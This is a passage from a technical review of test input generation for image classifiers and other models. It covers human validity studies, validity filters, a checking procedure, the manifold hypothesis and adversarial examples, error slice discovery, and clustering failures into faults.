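Neither filter uses the expected label. If a tool turns a 5 into a neat 6, both filters should accept the image even though its expected label, 5, is now wrong.

### Invalid tests and inflated coverage

Dola and colleagues ran DAIV on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, for four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers. DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. The rejection rate for DeepXplore's tests depended heavily on the type of change made to the image. On MNIST, DAIV rejected over 90% of the images in which a rectangle covered part of the digit, but under 1% of those with small patches.

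All three tools try to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. The measure is modelled on code coverage in ordinary software, where tests that run more of the code are usually better. Dola and colleagues found that invalid images also raise neuron coverage. On a small MNIST network with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests activated 36 neurons, or 69%. Adding its first 100 invalid tests brought the total to 42 neurons, or 81%. Across all their networks, tools and coverage measures, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. Searching for high coverage may therefore lead a tool to generate invalid images.

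However, the 42% figure depends on the filter. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, a model that computes an image's probability pixel by pixel, the new filter rejected every MNIST image from DLFuzz. The autoencoder had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three of the classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. Nobody had asked people to judge the images, so the experiment couldn't show which filter was more accurate.

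### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge images from five tools: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, a tool by Dunn and colleagues that alters the early layers of an image generator. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, always with 5 as the expected answer. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images with "pizza" as the expected answer. The classifier under test gave an answer other than the expected one for every image, so the tools would have reported all 1,080 as failures.

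Two people judged each image, and 220 took part in total. For the digits, they chose a numeral from 0 to 9 or said that the image was not a digit. Each survey included one obvious image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. They also dropped every image that one person judged valid and the other did not. The table gives the percentage of the remaining images that people judged valid, and the percentage of those valid images that kept their expected label.

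| | MNIST valid | Kept label | SVHN valid | Kept label | ImageNet valid | Kept label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

The ImageNet figures come from 20 images per tool, and only 10 for SINVAD, because the assessors disagreed about the other half.

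### House numbers that became other numbers

SINVAD's results on SVHN show why checking validity alone isn't enough. Of its 100 reported failures, the assessors agreed on 74 and judged 67 of those valid, which gives the 90% in the table. But only 9% of the 67, about six images, still showed a 5. The other 61 or so were readable house numbers with a different digit, such as a 1. If the classifier predicted 1 for an image showing a 1, SINVAD had reported a correct prediction as a failure.

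Some of the 61 may be real mistakes, since the classifier could have called that 1 a 7. The study counts a true misclassification only when people still see the expected digit. A tester can find the other mistakes by comparing the classifier's answer with both the digit people saw and the digit the tool expected.

DLFuzz's validity rate, 96%, is only slightly higher than SINVAD's. But half of its valid images kept their label, so about 35 of its 100 reported failures were real by the study's standard, nearly six times as many as SINVAD's. It is surprising that faint pixel noise would change half the labels. SVHN photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people might have misread some of them even without the noise. Showing the assessors some unaltered house numbers would have given a baseline for such errors.

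The assessors disagreed about 26 of SINVAD's 100 images, which were dropped. Between 67 and 93 of the 100 were valid, depending on how those 26 are counted. If nobody can confidently label an image that two people disagree about, the lower figure fits Riccio and Tonella's definition better. Even if all 26 were valid 5s, SINVAD would have found only about 32 real failures.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with a newer type of generator, the diffusion model, in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They searched the model's latent space for SVHN failures, first in small steps and then in steps ten times as large. They recruited 364 people to judge the images, two per image.

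| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 66 | 95 |
| Valid | 26 | 22 |
| Valid and kept label | 15 | 4 |

The large steps produced more reported failures, but the small steps produced almost four times as many that people confirmed. The diffusion model did much better on ImageNet pizzas, where 63 of the 73 failures reported with large steps were valid and kept their label. The share of a generator's reported failures that are valid and keep their label on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its share on another.

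### What the filters rejected

Riccio and Tonella also ran DAIV and SelfOracle on their images, with SelfOracle's false-alarm rate set to 0.01%. Averaged over filters and datasets, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But because most of the images were valid, a filter that accepted everything would have agreed with people 88% of the time, calculated the same way.

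On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including all six that people judged invalid. Riccio and Tonella think the autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges from ImageNet's photographs that they could rebuild almost any picture, including an incoherent patchwork of realistic parts.

The filters often made the opposite error, rejecting valid tests, when the tests looked unlike the training data. DeepJanus traces a digit's outline before changing it, so its SVHN images are black and white, while the training images are colour photographs. DAIV rejected all 100 of these images and SelfOracle rejected 99. People agreed about 76 of them and accepted 46 of those (61%) as valid. Few of these were useful tests, because only 9% had kept their label, but the filters could not detect that and would have rejected useful tests too.

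DAIV's results for DLFuzz on MNIST are stronger evidence that filters discard useful tests. Every MNIST training image has a pure black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to it. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 images that people had accepted, and at least 58 of those 59 still showed the expected digit, so more than half of the real failures would have been lost. SelfOracle rejected none of them, but it rejected 60 of the 75 valid images from DeepXplore and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Some of DeepXplore's lighting changes had turned digits almost completely black or white, and these images are probably easy for an autoencoder to rebuild.

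A filter trained on the training data measures how familiar an image looks. Extrapolated tests are meant to look unfamiliar, so the filter tends to discard them even when any person could read them. It tends to accept images from a generator trained on the same data. DAIV accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's images on all three datasets, including the house numbers that had changed digit. Comparing interpolated and extrapolated tests after such filtering would therefore favour the interpolated ones.

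### Which inputs deserve a test

These results reflect a disagreement about what a model should be able to handle. Dola and colleagues call an input valid if it comes from the training distribution. Training only gives reason to expect accuracy there, and developers who have to sort through hundreds of strange images may stop using the testing tool. Dola and colleagues propose that products check their inputs, as carefully written ordinary software does, using an out-of-distribution detector that returns an error for anything unfamiliar. Testers could then test the classifier only on inputs the detector accepts, and test the detector on a wider range.

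Riccio and Tonella treat an input as part of the task if people can recognise it. In their view, a digit on a slightly grey background is a fair test even if every training image had a black background, because a person would read it easily and expect the classifier to do the same.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the finished product has a detector. If it doesn't, the classifier will give an answer for the grey digit, and the user will act on it. A detector would keep the digit from reaching the classifier, but the product would still fail to read something legible. Testing the whole product on recognisable inputs catches both problems, so Riccio and Tonella's rule is the better default. Dola and colleagues' rule is useful for finding which component caused a failure.

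Invalid inputs can also be worth testing, to check how the system handles them. Jodat and colleagues point out that operator errors and faulty sensors will produce some invalid inputs, and that a system needs safeguards against them. The correct response to such an input is an error message or a request for help, so these tests belong in a separate set with their own expected answers.

### Filters that use distances, human labels or language models

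Several teams have looked for filters that agree better with people. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared DAIV and PixelCNN++ with two distance-based filters, DeepKNN and DeepSVDD. DeepKNN measures the distance between an image's features and those of its 50th or 100th nearest neighbour in the training data. DeepSVDD learns a sphere that encloses the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside it. The table gives each filter's average agreement with people, next to the figure for accepting every image.

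| | MNIST | Udacity driving images |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
| Accept everything | 84% | 75% |

The distance-based filters did better than the others, but only DeepSVDD on driving images did better than accepting every image, and only by 2 points. In this study, people judged 52% of SINVAD's MNIST images valid, whereas in Riccio and Tonella's study they judged all of them valid. The two teams used different classifiers and ways of settling disagreements, so a published validity rate can't replace checking one's own images.

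Another approach learns directly from human judgements. Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV, which compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as texture and shared visual information. A small classifier predicts from these measures whether people would accept the change. When the classifier's confidence is low, HiL-TV sends a few images to a person, retrains the classifier on the answers and repeats the prediction. It reached 97% accuracy on average, at least 12.9 percentage points more than two earlier filters given the same amount of manual work. That work was considerable, since people had labelled at least a quarter of the images before the comparison began. HiL-TV also needs an original image to compare with, so it doesn't suit images generated from scratch.

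Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, retrained existing vision networks on the human judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study. The resulting validator matched human judgements more often than six others on all three datasets tested, beating the best of them by up to 14%. The six included multimodal language models given the image and a written definition of validity. DeepNaqqal also worked on images from tools whose output was not in its training data. However, it predicts only whether an image is valid, so it would accept SINVAD's altered house numbers.

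*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a language model to check the expected answer as well. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by changing both the picture and the wording. In one example, "What color are the donuts?" becomes "Which color do these donuts have?" and the shading of the donuts shifts slightly. The tested model answers "brown" to the original and to each change alone, but "yellow" when both changes are present.

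The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, first receives the original input, its known answer and the altered input, and checks whether the answer still holds. It doesn't receive the tested model's output until a separate second call, so the output can't influence the first check. In the second call, it checks whether the output is correct. VLTest confirms a failure only if the known answer still holds and the output is wrong.

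Of 148,314 suspected failures, the judge confirmed 81.7%. The expected answer had changed in 14.8%, and 2.1% were invalid or too unclear to judge. In the remaining 1.4%, the model's answer was right but worded differently. Graduate students who checked samples agreed with 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of all the suspected failures were real, compared with about nine in ten of those the judge confirmed.

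Changes that are harmless separately can also alter the correct answer when combined. This happened in 8.3% of the suspected failures in which VLTest had changed both the picture and the text. A tester who combines changes therefore has to check the combined input, even after checking each change alone.

### A checking procedure

The following steps work for images and, with small changes, for text.

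1. **Write down what counts as valid.** For house numbers, this might be "a person can name the central digit". Decide separately whether the images also have to look realistic.
2. **Draw a random sample of reported failures.** Sample each generator and each type of change separately, because their error rates can differ widely. Don't first remove images with a filter trained on the training data. If a filter is necessary to save time, check some of its rejections too.
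3. **Mix in unaltered inputs with known answers.** They show how often people misread ordinary examples.
4. **Have two people label each input independently.** Hide the expected answer, the model's answer and the name of the tool. Include an option for "none of these". Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and count an input as unconfirmed if no two people agree.
5. **Compare the agreed label with both answers.** If the label matches the expected answer, the reported failure is real. If it matches the model's answer, the model was right. If it matches neither, the model made a mistake, but the test needs a new expected answer.
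6. **Report the count at every stage.** For SINVAD on SVHN, this would be 100 reported, 74 agreed, 67 valid and about 6 with the expected label. Include the uncertainty from sampling. If people confirm 16 failures out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 94%. If they confirm 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%.
7. **Use a language model only after measuring its errors.** If there are too many failures for people to check, a judge like VLTest's can label the rest. Choose one from a different family than the model under test, since related models may share mistakes. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends writing the judging criteria with people and comparing a sample of the verdicts with those of human experts. That sample should include failures the judge rejected, because otherwise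 the tester won't know how many real ones it threw away.

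## Where failures cluster on the data manifold

After confirming a set of failures, a tester next finds out where in the data they lie. If they lie in ordinary but thinly covered parts of the training distribution, a generator trained on the same data can produce more of them. If they lie off the data manifold, the tester needs rules or deliberate changes to the pixels to produce more. Researchers have used the manifold hypothesis to make several predictions about where failures lie, and the evidence supports some better than others.

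### A precise version of the hypothesis

The statement that data lie close to a surface of few dimensions is too loose to test, because a long enough curve can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, therefore limit which surfaces count. They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and allow only smooth surfaces with d dimensions, a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point near the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every part of it. A surface with sharp bends has a small reach. For given limits, the hypothesis is true if some allowed surface M satisfies

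average of (distance from x to M)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over the data distribution.

Their algorithm takes random samples and determines either that a suitable surface exists within limits looser by a constant factor, or that none exists within limits tighter by the same factor. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it grows with V/τ^d. For a reach τ of 0.1, 1/τ^d is 100 in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of samples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that the paper leaves key constants unspecified, so nobody can run the test in practice.

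The hypothesis describes data and says nothing about models. To predict where a model fails, researchers also have to assume that it learns the right answers where it has plenty of examples. Failures should then lie in some or all of these places:

- off the manifold, where the model had no training examples
- in thinly sampled parts of the manifold
- near the boundaries between classes, where a small change to an input can change the correct answer
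- in coherent regions, where similar inputs fail for the same reason.

### Adversarial examples off and on the manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined whether such images leave the manifold. For an image x with label y, a standard attack looks for pixel changes δ that maximise

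loss(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ 0.3

where f is the model and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Stutz and colleagues created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. For each adversarial letter, they searched for the closest image that these transformations could produce. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image with a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

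This shows that failures are easy to find off the manifold, but not that the manifold is free of them. The right angle is also unsurprising, because the transformations vary in only six dimensions while the images have 784 pixels. On average, less than 1% of the squared length of a random pixel change would lie along the surface.

To look for failures on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues moved the search into latent space. They trained a separate generator for each class, combining a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network. They encoded a test image as ten numbers, z, and looked for a small change ζ that maximises

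loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3

where dec is the decoder for class y. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, which is how the method tries to preserve the label. Some of the resulting images had lost the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than the pixel-level ones, but they turned up in every dataset.

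Stutz and colleagues then trained five classifiers for each size of training set, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The success rate of the pixel-level attack barely changed, except in models trained on adversarial examples. The link between test error and on-manifold success was clear for the letters and EMNIST but weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the classifier's real mistakes.

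"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new inputs from the training distribution. An image on the manifold could appear in ordinary data, so a large enough held-out set would include one like it. A pixel-level attack often changes background pixels that are constant in every real image, so the altered image would not appear in a held-out set of any size.

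The argument is sound for a perfect generator, but it doesn't establish how often such an image would appear. Test error counts mistakes on typical images, while the attack searches for the worst image in a neighbourhood. More training data also improves many things at once, so two quantities can fall together without measuring the same weakness.

Stutz and colleagues found more direct evidence in a second experiment, in which they added on-manifold adversarial examples to the training data. Test error on the letters fell substantially, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was a poorer approximation. When they replaced the generator with a search for the most damaging shifts, slants and rotations, the benefit returned on both datasets and was larger than the benefit from random transformations.

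On this evidence, interpolated tests reveal largely the same weaknesses as a held-out set and can reveal them faster. More training data from the same source should reduce the number of failures in these tests. If a model's test error falls sharply but its failure rate on interpolated tests doesn't, the tester should check the generator. Tests with small pixel changes measure a different property, which extra data alone hardly improved. For Fashion-MNIST, simple rules for shifting and rotating images were more useful than the learned generator.

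Other researchers had argued that accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples conflict, and Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset on which no model could have both. Stutz and colleagues object that an attacker on that dataset can change an input's true class, in which case the model should change its answer. They limit their own claim to a fixed model design with varying amounts of data, and accept that switching designs may improve one property while worsening the other.

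### Where training data are thin

Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, studied the effect of density using synthetic data. Each input was a single number drawn from one of two bell curves they had chosen, one for each class, so they could calculate the true probability of each class at any point. They trained a network on 10,000 samples from each of 9,000 pairs of curves and compared its probabilities with the true ones at about 140 points per pair.

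They related the errors to the density of the data and to a quantity they call sparsity:

sparsity(x) = |a₁(x) − a₂(x)| / (a₁(x) + a₂(x))

where a₁(x) and a₂(x) are the two classes' contributions to the density at x. Despite its name, sparsity doesn't measure how scarce the data are. It is 0 where the classes are equally common and 1 where only one of them occurs. Most of the large errors occurred where density was low and sparsity was high, but many points that met both conditions had small errors. Pan and colleagues call the conditions necessary but not sufficient.

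Two of their examples suggest why. In one, class 1 formed a narrow cluster around −7 and class 2 a wide cluster around 7. Below −10, the density of the narrow cluster falls below that of the wide one, so the more likely class switches from 1 to 2. Fewer than 100 of the 10,000 training points were in this region, and the network made large errors there. In the other example, the clusters were equally wide and centred on −2 and 2. Data were just as sparse below −20 and above 20, but the network's errors stayed small. Moving outwards in this example only makes the same class more likely, so a network that continues the trend from the middle gets the right answer.

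Rare inputs are therefore a reasonable place to look for failures, especially when the correct answer differs from the pattern in common inputs. A 7 drawn with thick strokes may be rare but still easy to read if thicker strokes never change the digit.

These errors are wrong probabilities, not necessarily wrong answers. Where two classes overlap in dense data, a perfect model can give each a probability of 50% and still be wrong half the time. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with synthetic MNIST digits generated from a two-dimensional map. Along a path from the 6s to the 1s, three peaks in the error coincided with three dips in density. But their sparsity formula for this experiment was different and also rises wherever every class is rare, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

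### Near class boundaries

A classifier that separates 4s from 9s mislabels the images that lie between its own border and the true one. If its border is nearly right, these failures lie close to it.

This fits the results of Byun and colleagues' guided search, which favoured images that made the classifier uncertain. Valid failures made up 9.3% of the images it generated for MNIST, about 42 times the share for random sampling, and 15.0% of those for Fashion-MNIST, less than three times the share for random sampling.

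A classifier that has learned the wrong feature can also fail far from its border. If it uses the clouds to distinguish castles from palaces, it may confidently classify a palace under a heavy grey sky as a castle. A search that stops at the nearest border could miss this fault, because the inputs near a border are the ones the classifier is uncertain about. To find such faults, researchers look for groups of similar inputs with high error rates.

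### Searching for coherent groups of failures

A slice is a group of inputs that share a characteristic, and an error slice is one on which a model does unusually badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. Error slice discovery is the search for such groups when nobody has labelled the characteristic.

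Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that became a standard point of comparison. Domino converts each image into an embedding with a model trained on pairs of images and text. It then sorts the images into groups by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is a group, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, correct label and predicted label of image i. The objective favours groups whose members look alike and have the same combination of correct and predicted labels. A larger γ puts more weight on the labels. Because the embedding model also handles text, Domino can look for a phrase that describes each group.

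Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data. In others, the class was correlated with an unrelated feature, or some labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For correlated features in photographs, it did worse than a simple baseline that only separated the data by correct and predicted label.

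On photographs, embeddings from two general-purpose models gave nearly 15 percentage points more precision than the tested classifier's own internal activations. A group of failures can thus be compact in one representation and scattered in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give a false sense of security, since they may miss important groups on which a model fails.

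Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, use the manifold hypothesis more directly. They approximate the manifold by linking each input to its nearest neighbours in an embedding. The manifold compactness of a slice is then the average number of these links that lead from one of its members to another. Their method, MCSD, gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

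Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a chosen share of the dataset. The first sum favours inputs that the model handles badly, the second favours inputs that are neighbours, and λ sets the balance.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 public cases from the Domino team's benchmark. The table shows what percentage of the ten highest-ranked inputs in a discovered slice belonged to the known weak group, on average. Spotlight and PlaneSpot are two other discovery methods.

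| | Correlated feature | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness in all three columns, as expected of a method that maximises it. The precision figures are better evidence that failures with a shared cause tend to be neighbours. However, the benchmark's groups come from labelled attributes and categories, such as hair colour, which general-purpose embeddings represent well. Failures that share a cause but differ in those attributes might not form a compact group.

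On real driving images, MCSD found slices consisting of night scenes. An object detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall and 53.8% in the slice MCSD found. Spotlight's slice had a similar score of 57.3%, but its images had less in common. The training and test images came from the same collection, so this was a weakness inside the training distribution. A tester might also have found it by using a fixed rule to darken daytime photographs.

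### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

Similar failures can have different causes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) separates two such causes with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size or the presence of a lake, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A tester can change one concept by hand and see how the class prediction changes.

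CB-SLICE uses this to score each concept by how much the class probabilities would change, on average, if the concept were fixed as present or absent. It keeps the highest-scoring concepts and groups the misclassified images by minimising

L = L_group + λ(L_true + L_pred)

L_group is low when each group's concept scores form a compact cluster. L_true is low when an image's group alone can predict its true concepts, and L_pred is low when the group alone can predict the model's predicted concepts. When all three are low, each group should contain images with the same kind of concept error.

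Konforti and colleagues tested it on four datasets with known weak groups. In the table, "top ten" is the percentage of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known group, and "whole slice" is the same percentage for all its images. The figures come from models that learned concepts and classes together.

| Dataset and known weak groups | Top ten, Domino | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Whole slice, Domino | Whole slice, CB-SLICE |
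|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds on water, water birds on land | 62 | 83 | 24 | 76 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 64 | 84 | 53 | 66 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86 | 91 | 40 | 86 |
| MNIST-Sum: uncoloured 1 and 1, rare 2 and 2 | 41 | 100 | 2 | 95 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage on whole slices because it groups only misclassified images, while Domino also includes images that the model got right. The comparison didn't include MCSD. CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and good concept labels, so a tester can't apply it directly to an existing classifier.

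Its explanations help testers choose further tests. In MNIST-Sum, a model adds two digits. In one slice, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. Because the model got a concept wrong, a tester could follow up with many styles of 3. In another slice, the model recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The experimenters had coloured 90% of the training examples of that pair red, and the model failed on uncoloured ones. It had the right concepts but had rarely seen them in this combination, so more styles of 1 would probably not help. A tester would do better to generate unusual combinations of familiar features, as CIT4DNN does.

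### When a slice doesn't match a concept

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites Johnson and colleagues' objection that a model which does badly on a discovered slice often doesn't do badly on the full set of inputs matching the slice's description. Suppose a detector is 90% accurate both by day and by night. It makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 night photographs, and a discovery method might return 50 of those mistakes as a slice. Every photograph in the slice would be a night scene that the detector got wrong, even though the detector is just as accurate at night as by day.

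The Waterbirds results show how a description can be too broad. Land birds on water are one of the dataset's known weak groups, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly. Konforti and colleagues traced one slice of failures to the narrower combination of a lake in the background and a bird the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized were water birds.

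A tester should therefore treat a slice as a hypothesis and check it on every input that fits the description, including those the model gets right. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, which uses language models to find these inputs. The user supplies a phrase such as "Muslim", and a language model labels each text in a dataset as related to it or not. This can catch texts that a keyword search would miss, such as a comment that mentions only Turkey. Of 26 groups with known membership, seven had significantly lower accuracy than the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other, although its labels were far from perfect. The tool can only confirm or reject hypotheses that a person or a discovery method has already produced.

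### Failures inside and outside the training span of a program writer

Experiments on images rarely give an exact distance between a test example and the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by listing about 7 million small arithmetic programs. Each program takes one number x and applies up to six operations, such as addition, division or a sine. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to write a program when given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. The transformer's program counted as correct if it reproduced every output.

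They placed the programs in two spaces, one that groups programs whose graphs have similar shapes and one that groups programs whose code has a similar structure. In each space, they drew a boundary at the distance from the centre that enclosed the nearest 80% of programs, rather than using a convex hull. They trained only on programs inside the boundary and tested on new programs from both sides. The table gives the percentage of programs solved in a single attempt and within ten attempts.

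| | Inside, one attempt | Outside, one attempt | Inside, ten attempts | Outside, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| New code structure | 18.8 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

Programs with unfamiliar behaviour were no harder than those inside the boundary, but unfamiliar structure reduced success on a single attempt by about 30%. "Outside the training data" is therefore too vague to predict failure unless the tester specifies how the input is new. Most attempts also failed on programs inside the boundary.

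Changing the proportions of different kinds of program had an even larger effect. Voigt and colleagues trained a model on a sample that emphasised varied behaviour. It solved 30.5% of new programs sampled in the same way, but only about 10% when the test emphasised varied structure or a mixture of both. All the samples came from the same full set of programs. A model trained on the mixture solved about 19% of each test set, so harder tests don't explain the drop. A tester who only tries inputs beyond the training range could miss this kind of weakness.

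To explain the errors, Voigt and colleagues measured the distance from each test program to its nearest neighbour in the training data. When the test sample differed from the training sample, the programs a model solved were closer on average to its training data than the ones it failed. On the mixed test set, which the training data covered well, solved and failed programs were about equally close. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models interpolate between similar training programs and have trouble when none are nearby.

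The distances are consistent with that account but don't prove it, since programs far from the training data may be harder for other reasons, such as length. Training a model on programs from both sides of the boundary would show how much of the difference comes from difficulty alone. The models were small, with at most eight layers, and wrote programs without working through intermediate steps. The gap for new code structure persisted as Voigt and colleagues increased model size within that range. They suggest that the high coding scores of large language models may often reflect dense training data, but they didn't test such models.

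### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

A language model stores an embedding for each token in its vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues tested whether these embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count should grow roughly as r^d, just as doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by four and a sphere's volume by eight. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should then be a straight line with slope d. If the slope changed significantly, they rejected the manifold hypothesis at that token.

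Another test checks for a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which can have more dimensions close up than from afar. A rope, for example, looks three-dimensional from nearby and like a line from a distance. For a fiber bundle, the slope may fall as r grows but shouldn't rise, so the test rejects this structure too if the slope rises significantly.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, small radius | Fiber bundle rejected, large radius |
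|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in 1,000 led to a rejection, but a single irregular point means the whole set is not a smooth manifold. After correction for the number of tests, the strongest rejection in each model had a p-value of 3 in 10 million or less. A token that passes may still have an irregular neighbourhood, since the test cannot confirm that a neighbourhood is regular. The results also depend on the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, the embeddings could still lie on a sharply curved manifold.

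Many of the irregular tokens were fragments of words or could appear only at the start of a word. Some could form words with more than one meaning. Robinson and colleagues conclude that if two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains an irregular token, the model's response to that one will probably be less stable.

They support this with mathematics. They prove that a longer context can't permanently remove the irregularities, and that for typical transformers these carry through to the output if the number of collected output tokens, m, satisfies

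2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

where w is the length of the context in tokens, ℓ is the length of each embedding and d is the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the embeddings. For Mistral 7B, with w and ℓ both 4,096 and an estimated d of 48, 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT2, the estimate of d from small radii gives 1,038 tokens, more than its context of 1,024, so the theorem doesn't apply. The estimate from larger radii gives only 38.

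The theorem doesn't quantify how much a response would vary, and Robinson and colleagues leave that measurement to future experiments. A tester could write pairs of prompts with the same meaning, where only one prompt in each pair contains an irregular token. The tester could then run each prompt many times and compare how much the answers vary. The prompts in each pair would need to match in other ways, such as how common their words are, because rare words might cause unstable answers on their own.

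The results also concern single tokens, before the model combines them into a representation of a sentence. Testers use embeddings of whole texts to judge how close a prompt is to the training data, and the results don't show whether those embeddings lie near a manifold.

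## Comparing what the two kinds of test find

After people confirm which reported failures are real, a tester can compare what the two kinds of test found. The number of confirmed failures is a poor measure because it favours a method that finds one weakness and produces many examples of it. Researchers have therefore tried to count causes instead, by grouping similar failures or by planting known faults. They have also retrained models on one group of failures to see which others disappear.

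### Counting faults by clustering failures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults in an image classifier in four steps:

1. **Extract features.** They collect the images that the classifier gets wrong, from both the training set and the test set. VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 numbers. They add two more, for the true class and the class the model predicted.
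2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Points in 514 dimensions are too thinly spread for most clustering methods, so a program called UMAP maps them into a smaller space while trying to keep neighbours together.
3. **Cluster.** Another program, HDBSCAN, treats each dense region as a cluster and sets isolated points aside as noise. Each cluster counts as one fault.
4. **Check the clusters.** They try many settings and keep the one with the best scores on two standard measures. One of these, the silhouette score, is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. They also inspect charts of the features to see whether the images in a cluster share a pattern.

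One classifier, only 87.85% accurate, misread 1,215 MNIST test images, and the method found 85 clusters among them, or about 14 failures per fault. The best MNIST classifiers misread so few test images that a tester would have to cluster failures on generated images instead.

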